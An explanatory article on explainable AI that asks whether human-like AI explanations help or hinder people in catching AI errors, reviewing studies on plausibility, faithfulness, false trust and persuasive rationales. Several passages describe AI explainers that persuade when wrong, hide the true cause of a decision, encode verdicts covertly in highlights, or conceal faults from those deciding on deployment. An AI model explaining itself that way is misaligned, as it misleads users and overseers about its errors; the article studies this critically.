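# Should AI explanations resemble human ones if people are to catch the AI's errors?

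## Human-like explanations and the errors people need to catch

An AI explanation accompanies an AI system's answer and gives reasons for the answer or describes how the system reached it. The research field of explainable AI developed around specialised systems, such as image classifiers, whose workings meant little to their users. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually justify their answers in ordinary prose that anyone can read. The reader (the recipient) still has to decide whether to accept the answer of the explainer, the system or person giving the explanation.

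Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, put that decision to people recruited online. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered "yes" and supported this with a fluent paragraph that put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million. Two thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, so the figures contradict the answer. A reader who does the calculation will reject the answer, but one who takes the figures as a sign of care may well accept it. The researchers obtained the text from ChatGPT in the summer of 2024 by asking it why the wrong answer was correct, and they report that simply asking the question produced similar text.

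People explain themselves partly to persuade and to look competent, so an AI explanation that resembles a human one might be easy to follow and, for the same reason, easy to believe when it is wrong. Some researchers recommend that AI systems explain themselves as people do, others hold that such explanations hide errors, and a third group thinks resemblance matters less than whether the recipient can check the answer.

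### Three senses of "human-like"

An explanation can resemble a human one in form, in content or in purpose, and it can do any of these without the others.

An explanation has human form when it uses ordinary language and gives only a few selected causes. Someone who says she cancelled a picnic because of the rain doesn't describe the weather system that brought it, and listeners don't expect her to. Chatbots write explanations in this form by default. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the format alone often creates a strong impression of transparency.

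Human content means agreement with the reasons that people gave. To measure it, researchers ask annotators to mark the words in a text that justify a label, then score how much the system's choice of words overlaps with theirs. Herrewijnen and colleagues use hate speech to illustrate a weakness of this method. Annotators read the same message differently and justify their labels differently, so using a single reference explanation makes one person's reasons the standard for everybody.

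An explanation's human purpose is what it does for the explainer. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw on the social sciences to list what people use explanations for: learning, checking that the other person has understood, teaching, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. Persuasion differs from the other uses because the explainer wants agreement, while the recipient of an AI explanation wants to understand the decision, even when it is right.

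An AI explanation can resemble a human one in content or in form. A heat map that covers just the spot a radiologist would circle on an X-ray does so only in content, while a chatty paragraph whose reasons no expert would give does so only in form. People who disagree about whether AI explanations should be human-like may therefore be talking about different things, one about plain prose and the other about writing meant to persuade.

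### Kinds of AI explanation

Highlighted input marks the words in a text that supposedly determined the answer, and a heat map does the same for regions of an image. A written rationale is a sentence or paragraph of reasons, such as the one about Brazil. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. An explanation is post-hoc if the explainer produces it after the answer, to account for or justify that answer. Because "post-hoc" refers only to timing, a written rationale or a heat map may also be post-hoc.

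A post-hoc explanation can come from a different system than the one that gave the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one language model, DeepSeek R1, solve exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and another, DeepSeek V3, write the post-hoc explanations. They told V3 to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They also tried a two-sided explanation, which gives the case for and against the answer. They note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of reasoning traces instead of the traces themselves.

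### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, even if the answer is wrong or the explanation misdescribes how it was produced. It is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines plausibility somewhat differently, calling an explanation plausible when it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", which is more about resembling human reasoning than about persuading people. Researchers often treat resemblance and persuasiveness as the same thing, and score plausibility either by asking people for ratings or by measuring overlap with human reasons.

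Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented film review to show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short, but an AI system wrongly classifies the review as negative. The system has two parts: a selector picks out some words, and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. In this hypothetical case, "Iran" was so strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data that replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the classification positive. The selector has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people do not like to give a country as their reason. It therefore reacts to "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". The recipient sees what looks like a simple misreading of one word. The highlight even counts as faithful by the criterion then usual in the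 field, because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector had in effect already made the decision because of "Iran", which the explanation leaves out. Jacovi and Goldberg give this as one reason to treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

The opposite case, a faithful explanation that seems implausible, is less sinister and probably more common. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its list of weights completely and accurately describes how it works. But Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* that nothing guarantees a lay user will find the list plausible. They also recall a well-known image classifier that learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. A faithful heat map for that classifier would highlight the snow, which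 would look like a faulty explanation but would be very useful, because it would show people that the classifier was relying on the wrong feature.

A viewer cannot tell which it is by looking at the map. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) warns against judging an explanation's correctness by whether it looks reasonable, since a strange explanation may accurately show that the model learned nonsense. A sensible-looking map can also mislead. Some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses no information about the classifier. Such a map follows the dog's outline, and the viewer assumes that the classifier relied on the dog. According to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a sensible map may mean that the model and the explanation method both work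 or that both have failed, while an odd map may mean that the model is bad or that the method is. A viewer who goes by looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four situations.

A faithful explanation can also be useless to the person who receives it. A selector might encode its verdict for the predictor in the positions of its highlights, or in the number of commas they include, regardless of what the highlighted words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible in existing systems by training a separate classifier to recover the verdict from the highlights' positions alone. On a two-way sentiment task, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the classifier reached 52, 60 and 63 per cent for three systems. This does not prove that the predictors used the signal, but nothing in the systems' design prevented it.

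Whether the answer is right is independent of both properties. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may give a wrong answer with a faithful explanation, and a puzzle that spread on social media in February 2026 seems to be an instance. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), sample replies from Gemini and DeepSeek support the same advice with numbered lists of reasons, including the inefficiency of driving such a short distance.

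Yet "it is close" may be a fair account of what produced the advice. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven openly available models. In each model, the preference for walking declined with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short way makes sense. The need to bring the car only shifted the curve towards driving. These were not the models in the sample replies, and the test measured behaviour rather than inner workings, so the match is only suggestive. If it holds, the explanation was faithful and plausible to a hasty reader, even though the advice was useless.

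### What there is to catch

The most obvious flaw is a wrong answer, but a recipient may also need to find a bad step, meaning a false premise or faulty inference in the explanation. Kim and colleagues observed this in a smaller study in which people used ChatGPT directly. Asked how many grains of rice land on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles from each square to the next, ChatGPT started from a wrong assumption about the size of the board. The participant first judged the answer correct and noticed the error only after checking sources. A bad step does not always make the answer wrong, but a recipient who plans to reuse the reasoning needs to know about it.

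An undisclosed cause is a factor, such as the word "Iran", that influenced the AI's answer but is missing from its explanation. It can also influence a correct answer, and people who check only the answers will then miss it.

A single answer seldom reveals that an explainer is generally unreliable. The husky classifier may do well until it is shown a husky on a lawn. Li and colleagues found a less visible case using 100 pairs of everyday questions. The questions in each pair differed by a small edit that removed a hidden obstacle, such as changing the object someone has to move from a couch to a lamp. After the obstacle was removed, ten language models still chose the cautious option in 12 to 39 per cent of trials, compared with about 10 per cent for human raters. A model with this habit answers the couch question correctly, but its answer is poor evidence that it took the couch's weight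 into account.

Recipients need different things from an explanation to find each of these flaws. To find an undisclosed cause, they need either a faithful explanation or the chance to experiment, as with "Hawaii". They can find a wrong answer even when the explanation is unfaithful. The population figures refute "yes" whether or not they played any part in producing it, and Kim and colleagues accordingly define an explanation as support for the answer, with no assumption about the model's process. But recipients cannot count on finding such a contradiction, since only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in that experiment contradicted themselves.

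### How to measure error detection

Researchers show recipients a set of answers, some right and some wrong, and record which ones they accept. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance. Counting these acceptances is not enough, because the count also falls when people simply grow suspicious of everything. The ability of interest is discrimination: accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, as distinct from a general readiness to accept. Palod and colleagues add a measure they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong:

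False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ (right answers accepted + wrong answers accepted)

In an invented example that illustrates the measures, recipients judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers, first with no explanation and then with two kinds of explanation, A and B. Accuracy is the share of the 200 answers that they judge correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
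|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 50 | 55% | 45.5% |
| Explanation A | 75 | 65 | 55% | 46.4% |
| Explanation B | 70 | 40 | 65% | 36.4% |

A makes recipients readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. It raises acceptance of right answers from 60 to 75 per cent, but it also raises acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points, so accuracy does not change. A would look better than B only if wrong answers were ignored. B improves discrimination, meaning that recipients accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. When right and wrong answers are equally numerous, accuracy is 50 per cent plus half the gap between the two acceptance rates. The gap is 10 points with no explanation, 10 with A and 30 with B.

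False trust needs more careful interpretation. Under A it rises by less than one point, although recipients accept 30 per cent more errors than before, because they also accept more right answers. False trust can also fall without any gain in discrimination. Suppose a blanket warning makes people accept only 45 right and 35 wrong answers. Overreliance drops from 50 cases to 35 and false trust drops to 43.8 per cent, but accuracy stays at 55 per cent.

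The measure also depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right and people accepted them at the rates for A, they would accept 675 right and 65 wrong answers. False trust would be 8.8 per cent, even though people would be no better at spotting errors. For this reason, Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their study wrong. The rates they measured, between 41 and 47 per cent, should therefore be compared with the 50 per cent that would result if people accepted right and wrong answers equally often.

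## The case for modelling AI explanations on human ones

Some AI systems give explanations that only a specialist can read. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends a change in medication and supports it with a list of scores: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. The scores may accurately reflect the system's calculation, but a nurse can't tell from them why the change makes medical sense. In response to this problem, researchers who want AI explanations to resemble human ones propose to study how people explain things to each other and to build systems that do the same.

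Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, gives the fullest statement of this view. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He thinks the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

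### What people expect of an explanation

Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by features such as the number of legs, eyes and wings. A user asks why the program labelled a picture a spider.

According to Miller, a user who asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" usually has an unstated alternative in mind. The user expected another label, perhaps "beetle", and wants to know why the program chose "spider" instead. "Because it has eight legs, and beetles have six" is a good answer. If the user had asked why one picture was a fly and another a beetle, the legs would have been irrelevant, since both have six. The program should then mention the eyes, because Miller's simplified fly has five and his beetle has two. The alternative the user has in mind therefore determines which cause is worth giving. It also shows the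 explainer which part of the system's behaviour puzzles the user.

The spider also differs from the beetle in its eyes and wings, but the answer includes only the legs. As with the cancelled picnic, one or two causes are enough, and people select them in fairly predictable ways. They favour abnormal causes. People find "faulty seals" a better explanation for the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than "oxygen in the atmosphere". The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every launch. People also favour simple explanations, sometimes over more probable ones. In an experiment that Miller describes, Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one cause or from several separate ones. Participants still leaned towards the single cause, though less strongly, when she gave them figures that made the combination more likely.

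Explanation is also a form of conversation. In Miller's example, the user then asks how the program knows there are eight legs, and the program highlights the legs it counted. The user objects that an octopus can also have eight legs, and the program replies that it classifies only arthropods. People in conversation try to say what is relevant and leave out what the listener already knows. One study in Miller's survey tested this with a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Participants had to explain the assault to a partner. Some believed the partner already knew about George, and others believed the partner knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose causes they thought would be news to the partner.

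The survey also includes evidence against keeping explanations short. Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations given with song recommendations and found that people understood the recommender best when the explanations were both correct and complete. But these explanations took more effort relative to their benefit.

Miller also recognises that an explainer and a recipient may want different things. He writes that if a system's explanation is meant to win a person's trust, persuading them that the decision is correct could sometimes be "more important than actually transferring the true cause". He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if we want people to act in some positive way. Later in the survey he suggests that a system meant to win trust should consider how simple, general and coherent an explanation is "beside or even above likelihood". These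 remarks depend on the designer's aim, and elsewhere Miller treats truth as a necessary part of a good explanation. But the recipient cannot see which aim the designer chose. Miller later proposed that systems give evidence for and against each option.

### Machines as agents with reasons

Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle argue that the habits of human conversation should apply to machines, because people already treat machines as agents. As Miller summarises the argument, people assign human traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel observed this tendency to assign human traits in 1944, when people who watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving about a screen described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining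 Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, 2025) reported the same tendency for self-driving vehicles.

Malle has described how people explain behaviour. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as a fall, by its causes, and intentional behaviour mainly by what the agent wanted and believed. They may also mention background factors, such as personality, or what enabled the agent to succeed. His model also covers how people shape what they say to control how others see them. On this view, a delivery robot that took a long route should say that it wanted to avoid a corridor it believed to be crowded, rather than print the score it had calculated for each route.

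Miller thinks the scheme is especially promising for planning systems, because their programmers often give them explicit goals and a model of their surroundings. The words "wanted" and "believed" can then refer to something in the robot's program. An image classifier has no comparable goals, so a statement about what it wanted would be easy to understand but describe nothing in the system.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned a related idea into a mathematical theory. They propose that people first assume that an AI will decide as they would themselves. When people see an explanation, they compare it with the one that they would have given. For a picture and a possible label, the theory combines these two steps by Bayes' rule:

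P(label | explanation, picture) ∝ P(label | picture) × P(explanation | label, picture)

The first term on the right is the person's guess, before seeing any explanation, about which label the AI chose. The second is the probability that the person would give this explanation for that label, and it falls exponentially as the explanation looks less like the person's own.

Suppose that a picture shows both a toaster and a quill. A viewer thinks that the AI probably labelled it "toaster" and gives that label a probability of 70 per cent and "quill" 30 per cent. She then sees a heat map concentrated on the feather, which she considers four times as likely if the label was "quill". The new weights are 0.7 × 1 for "toaster" and 0.3 × 4 for "quill", so the probability of "quill" rises to 1.2 ÷ 1.9, or about 63 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

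Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which an image classifier had mislabelled. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen. Of these participants, 41 saw only the photograph and 46 also saw a heat map. To estimate what explanations people would give, the researchers asked separate groups to outline the regions that mattered for each label.

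Without a heat map, participants expected the classifier to be right in 73 per cent of trials, although it was right on only a third of the photographs. The maps improved their guesses by about 14 percentage points where the classifier was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points where it was right. The theory's predictions closely tracked people's answers across the pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But on 33 of the 89 pictures, the map made people's guesses worse.

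These results suggest that people can notice an AI's mistake by comparing its explanation with their own, but they do not show that explanations should be made more human. The maps came from an analysis of the classifier, and nobody had adjusted them to look sensible. If someone had redrawn them to match what people would highlight for the correct label, the mismatch that revealed the errors would have disappeared. The participants could also recognise most of the objects themselves and had to guess the classifier's label, whereas a person who consults an AI usually sees its answer and doesn't know whether it is right.

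### Rationales and stories

Other researchers have built systems that explain themselves as a person would. Harrison and Ehsan (2018) introduced AI rationalization, which explains a machine's behaviour in natural language for people who are not AI experts. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, describe its successor, rationale generation, as producing the explanation a person might have given if they had performed the same action and thought aloud. They adapted a machine-translation network to produce such sentences for a robot. The rationales are post-hoc, and the researchers accept that such methods reveal less about the mechanism in return for being easier to understand.

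They tested the rationales on 96 students taking an AI course and 53 people with no background in AI. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. One robot gave rationales, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they were, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

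People ranked the robot that gave rationales highest overall. Its odds of receiving a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the robot that only announced its moves, and that robot's odds were 2.66 times those of the robot that gave numbers. But people without an AI background clearly preferred the rationales to the plain announcements only on friendliness.

Language models have made such explanations much easier to produce. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn technical explanations into short narratives called XAIstories. One version starts from SHAP, a widely used method that assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to a model's prediction. For a rejected loan application, GPT-4 receives the applicant's details, the SHAP values and the model's decision. The researchers prompt it to write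 a plausible, fluent story of no more than eight sentences that uses only the most important inputs and ends with a summary. They note that the length limit and the summary can make a narrative more persuasive.

In one survey, more than 90 per cent of respondents from the general public found AI explanations written as stories convincing. Among data scientists, 83 per cent said they would probably use them to explain a model to a general audience. In a test on credit decisions, people answered significantly more comprehension questions correctly with a story than with SHAP values alone. This result is better evidence than the ratings because it shows that people learned something about the model's decision, such as how a change in the application would probably affect it.

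None of the surveys measured whether people could detect a wrong decision. The comprehension test asked what credit decision the respondent would make, but that question had no known answer, unlike the other three. Another survey used images that a classifier had mislabelled. More than 75 per cent of participants found GPT-4's explanation of the mistake at least as convincing as their own, but they knew from the start that the classifier was wrong.

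A story also contains more than the scores behind it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes narratives, which link inputs to the decision by cause and effect, from older descriptions that only put the scores into sentences. If SHAP shows that a short period of employment counted against an applicant, a story might add that people in new jobs have less secure incomes. That is reasonable general knowledge, but the scores do not show that the model used it. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a partial safeguard, in which a second language model extracts the narrative's claims so that they can be compared with the SHAP values. This comparison cannot test the added assumptions, because the SHAP values contain nothing to compare them with.

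### Explanations for everyday users

A recent version of the view starts from the user's need for a sensible reason. Meske and colleagues distinguish "How did the algorithm decide?", which matters to developers and auditors, from "Why does this make sense?", which matters to the person who has to act. They recommend giving that person an explanation that makes sense in their own situation, which they call contextual plausibility, rather than exhaustive detail about the algorithm. They drew on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nurses wanted concrete examples and explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague, and none asked how the algorithm worked.

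Under Meske and colleagues' proposal, an explanation may omit a minor factor, but it may not give a reason that the underlying model or evidence doesn't support. They warn that plausible explanations that are unfaithful or untrue invite too much trust where the stakes are highest. They illustrated the proposal with mockups of nursing apps, which no users have tested.

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, suggest that when a service robot surprises its user, an explanation the user will understand or accept may be better than the true one, provided it fits the robot's behaviour in the situations the user is likely to see. They require the true reason when the explanation is for an accident investigation or legal compliance. But everyday users also need to notice faults. Sheh and Monteath acknowledge that an explanation fitted to past behaviour may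 fail to predict what a system does in new cases, and that the user may be unable to tell it from a true one.

### Recognising a bad reason

The best argument that human-like explanations help people catch errors is that people can spot a bad reason in familiar language but not in an unfamiliar plot. One of Meske and colleagues' mockups recommends a particular dressing and cites the condition of the tissue and the amount of fluid in the wound. A nurse who can see that the description is wrong has grounds to reject the advice. She could learn from a score of +0.15 for "fluid" that fluid influenced the recommendation, but not why it should favour that dressing, so she could not use her training to judge the reason.

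Suppose Miller's program mistakes a beetle's two antennae for legs and answers "spider". Its explanation, "because it has eight legs", is false, and anyone can check it against the picture. If the user asks where the legs are, the program highlights the antennae along with the real legs, so the user can see the mistake. But the short explanation leaves out the wings, which would have been another sign that the animal was not a spider.

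Ehsan and colleagues provide evidence that unfamiliar formats can also mislead people. Their third robot displayed numbers estimating how good each available action was, without explaining what the numbers meant. A small minority of the AI students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number. Many others took the numbers as proof of a logical method and expected to use them to diagnose faults. The students ranked this robot as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. Participants without an AI background rated the three robots about equally intelligent, although they ranked the one with numbers last on everything else. Some of them treated the difficulty of understanding it as a sign of intelligence.

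Replacing prose with technical output therefore doesn't protect people from unearned trust. But the study doesn't show that human-sounding explanations are safer. All three robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves, including the ones that led to failure, so none deserved more confidence than the others. Yet the AI students had the most confidence in the robot that gave rationales, and some took its longer explanations as evidence of complex thought.

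People can also be satisfied with an explanation and understand it without detecting the AI's error. A bank employee might read a story explaining a rejected loan, find it clear and correctly report that the applicant's short employment counted against them, without noticing that the rejection was a mistake. To support the argument about familiar reasons, researchers would have to compare how well people tell correct decisions from wrong ones when the same reason is given in plain language or as a chart. None of the studies behind this view made this comparison.

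## The case that human-like explanations hide errors

A nurse can recognise a bad reason for choosing a dressing only if the system gives her one. Critics of human-like explanations expect a system modelled on human explainers to give her a good-sounding reason, whatever produced its recommendation. Their argument has three steps:

1. People often explain themselves in order to convince others.
2. A system that developers build or score to resemble human explainers acquires the same aim.
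3. An explainer that convinces equally well when right and when wrong tells the recipient nothing about whether the answer is right.

Step 1 is a claim about psychology and step 2 is a claim about training. Either could be false, or true only of some people or some systems. Step 3 is a logical step that holds for any explainer that is equally convincing whether its answer is true or false. An explainer that tries to convince may not achieve this, because false answers may be harder to defend.

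The computer scientist Zachary Lipton gave an early version of the argument in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He noted that decision-makers in hiring and college admissions cite virtues such as leadership or originality, which often disguises racial or gender discrimination. A rejected applicant hears a respectable reason and cannot find out the real one. Lipton warned that developers who optimise explanations to placate users might, deliberately or not, reproduce this behaviour on a large scale.

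### What a convincing explanation is worth

Suppose that 70 per cent of an AI system's answers are right, and that a convincing explanation accompanies 95 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right once the recipient has seen a convincing explanation:

P(right | convincing) = P(right) × P(convincing | right) ÷ [P(right) × P(convincing | right) + P(wrong) × P(convincing | wrong)]

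= 0.7 × 0.95 ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.665 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 84.7%

The recipient should therefore be 84.7 per cent confident. Now suppose the system gets better at justifying wrong answers, so that they also come with a convincing explanation 95 per cent of the time. The recipient's confidence should then be 0.665 ÷ (0.665 + 0.285), or 70 per cent, the same as before the explanation.

The same thing happens whenever right and wrong answers get convincing explanations at the same rate. If that rate is c, the rule gives 0.7c ÷ (0.7c + 0.3c), and c cancels out, leaving 0.7. An explainer that convinces people a fifth of the time, whether or not its answer is right, is therefore as uninformative as one that nearly always convinces them.

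For 1,000 answers, the numbers are as follows:

| Wrong answers explained convincingly | Explanation seen | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Convincing | 665 | 120 | 84.7% |
| 40% | Unconvincing | 35 | 180 | 16.3% |
| 95% | Convincing | 665 | 285 | 70% |
| 95% | Unconvincing | 35 | 15 | 70% |

A recipient who accepts an answer only if its explanation is convincing catches 180 of the 300 errors before the change and 15 after it. If she hasn't noticed the change, she remains 84.7 per cent confident in the answers she accepts, although only 70 per cent of them are now right. She has little chance of noticing, because the explanations of right answers look the same as before.

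The calculation assumes that the recipient learns only whether the explanation is convincing. A recipient who works out two thirds of 430 million learns more than that from the paragraph about Brazil, however convincing it seemed at first.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had language models and, in one experiment, people argue for assigned answers. In that experiment, participants trusted the models 83 per cent of the time and the human advisers 65 per cent. Across the research, Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, and this advantage appeared only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that explanations increased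 reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones.

### Plausibility as an aim

Jacovi and Goldberg make the best-known case for the step about training. They treat plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, whereas most researchers treat it as a property of the explanation. The explainer then aims to persuade while the recipient wants to understand, which they describe as a game-theoretic mismatch between two players. The mismatch may do little harm when the answer is right, since an honest account of a good decision can also be persuasive. When the answer is wrong, an explanation meant to persuade covers up the mistake that one meant to help the recipient understand would expose. They compare this to the difference between an intentional lie and an innocent mistake.

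Their film review example, in which a classifier reacts to "Iran" but highlights "disappointed", shows how training could produce such a cover-up without anyone intending it. The developers reward the selector for matching human highlights and the whole system for classifying reviews correctly. "Disappointed" is a more acceptable reason than "Iran" but a less reliable predictor, because reviewers also write "not disappointed". The selector can meet both goals by highlighting "disappointed" only when "Iran" has already moved it towards a negative verdict. The predictor then learns that a highlighted "disappointed" reliably indicates a negative review. A developer who reads the highlight will try to correct how the system handles "disappointed" and leave the association with "Iran" in place.

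The example is invented, so it shows only that this can happen. It also clarifies what it means for a system to acquire an aim. Training favoured outputs that matched the reasons people find acceptable, so the result is the same as if the selector wished to convince people, though it has no such wish.

Other systems face similar pressure. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg note that training programs to write explanations from human examples favours plausibility but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue that developers who optimise explanations merely to convince people of a foregone conclusion are in effect training the system to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. They worry that such a system could hide its own dangerous faults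 from the people deciding whether to deploy it. Ordinary training can create this pressure too, because chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their replies.

The organisation that runs an AI system may also want its explanations to convince. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases in which the provider's interests oppose the recipient's, as when a lender rejects an application. A complex model's decision has no single correct post-hoc explanation, so the lender can choose one that the applicant will find hard to contest. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations increased trust in an unfair model for bail decisions among 47 law students.

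### Scoring explanations by agreement with people

Researchers also reward resemblance when they score explanation methods by how much the explanations overlap with what people marked. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, argue that nobody should use this score, called plausibility, as a goal. An expanded version, *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), reports that in a survey of 181 papers that proposed an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and evaluated it quantitatively, 68 scored plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. In their 2025 review, Dembinsky and colleagues still list alignment with human expectations as a desirable property of explanations.

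Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there, whatever the observer expects. It makes sense to judge a classifier against human knowledge, because its task is to get the answer right. But an explanation should be judged against the classifier's actual process, which may differ from any process a person would use. Scoring an explanation against human reasons confuses these standards and penalizes explanations that accurately show an unexpected process.

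Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits and used the model's own arithmetic as its explanation, which is faithful by construction. They then changed the weights so that the top left corner of the image contributed most to every digit's score. This raised all ten scores by the same amount, so the classifications did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent. They tested the explanations before and after the change with the pointing game, a popular plausibility test that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The result fell from 100 per cent to zero, although the explanation was still an accurate record of the arithmetic.

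The demonstration shows that a faithful explanation can get a low plausibility score, but the altered model is unusual. A pixel that raises every digit's score equally cannot explain why the model chose a 7 over a 1. By Miller's standard, a good explanation tells us why one outcome occurred rather than another, so it should not mention the corner, and a low plausibility score for mentioning it would have been correct.

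Plausibility matters for error detection because it affects whether people accept an AI's opinion. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours as high or low grade on 25 scans. The surgeons gave a first judgment, saw the AI's opinion and a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible maps make surgeons more likely to accept the AI's opinion. Some of the association may run the other way, since a surgeon who already shares the AI's opinion has reason to find its map plausible.

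If plausibility raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, the person and the AI together cannot outperform the better of the two. Jin and colleagues prove this for a simple arrangement in which the person either adopts the AI's answer or relies on her own. Suppose that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, the person is right 60 per cent of the time, and she accepts 80 per cent of its answers without regard to their correctness. The team's accuracy is then a weighted average:

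0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%

This average cannot exceed 70 per cent, however often she accepts the AI's answers. She would do as well by accepting every answer, so her judgment and the explanation add nothing. The proof assumes that the explanation's plausibility determines how likely she is to accept the answer, and that her own accuracy does not depend on which answers she rejects. People who mostly overrule the AI on cases they know well can beat the average even if the explanations are useless.

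Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong answer a misleading explanation. They compared 16 methods of producing heat maps for models that graded brain tumours, and found that methods whose maps were more plausible on average also produced more misleading ones. But a method that places more of its highlights inside the tumour on every scan will do so whether the model graded the scan correctly or not. Like Explanation A in the invented example of 200 answers, such a method makes more errors look acceptable without necessarily making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

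An earlier result from Jin's group bears more directly on the logical step. In two medical imaging tasks, they found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between heat maps for correct and incorrect predictions. A doctor who checked whether a map looked right would have learned little or nothing about whether the prediction was correct. Another analysis was slightly more favourable, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between a map's plausibility and the quality of the model's decision in tumour grading.

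### Describing and persuading

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or limits. By this definition, simplifying an explanation counts as persuasion even when the only aim is to make it understandable. Herman gives the example of decision trees, which represent a model as a branching series of questions. Researchers fit a tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10 so that people can follow it.

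Herman's definition therefore covers nearly everything Miller recommends, including giving only one or two causes. It is too broad to identify explanations that hide errors, but it does draw attention to how researchers choose among methods. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations. If their expectations are mistaken, an explanation will at some point score well in user tests because it repeats the mistake. Researchers publish the methods that score best and others imitate them, so the field can come to favour persuasive explanations without anyone deciding that it should. Herman proposes producing a fully descriptive explanation first and simplifying it in a separate step, so that researchers can see how much each simplification reduces faithfulness.

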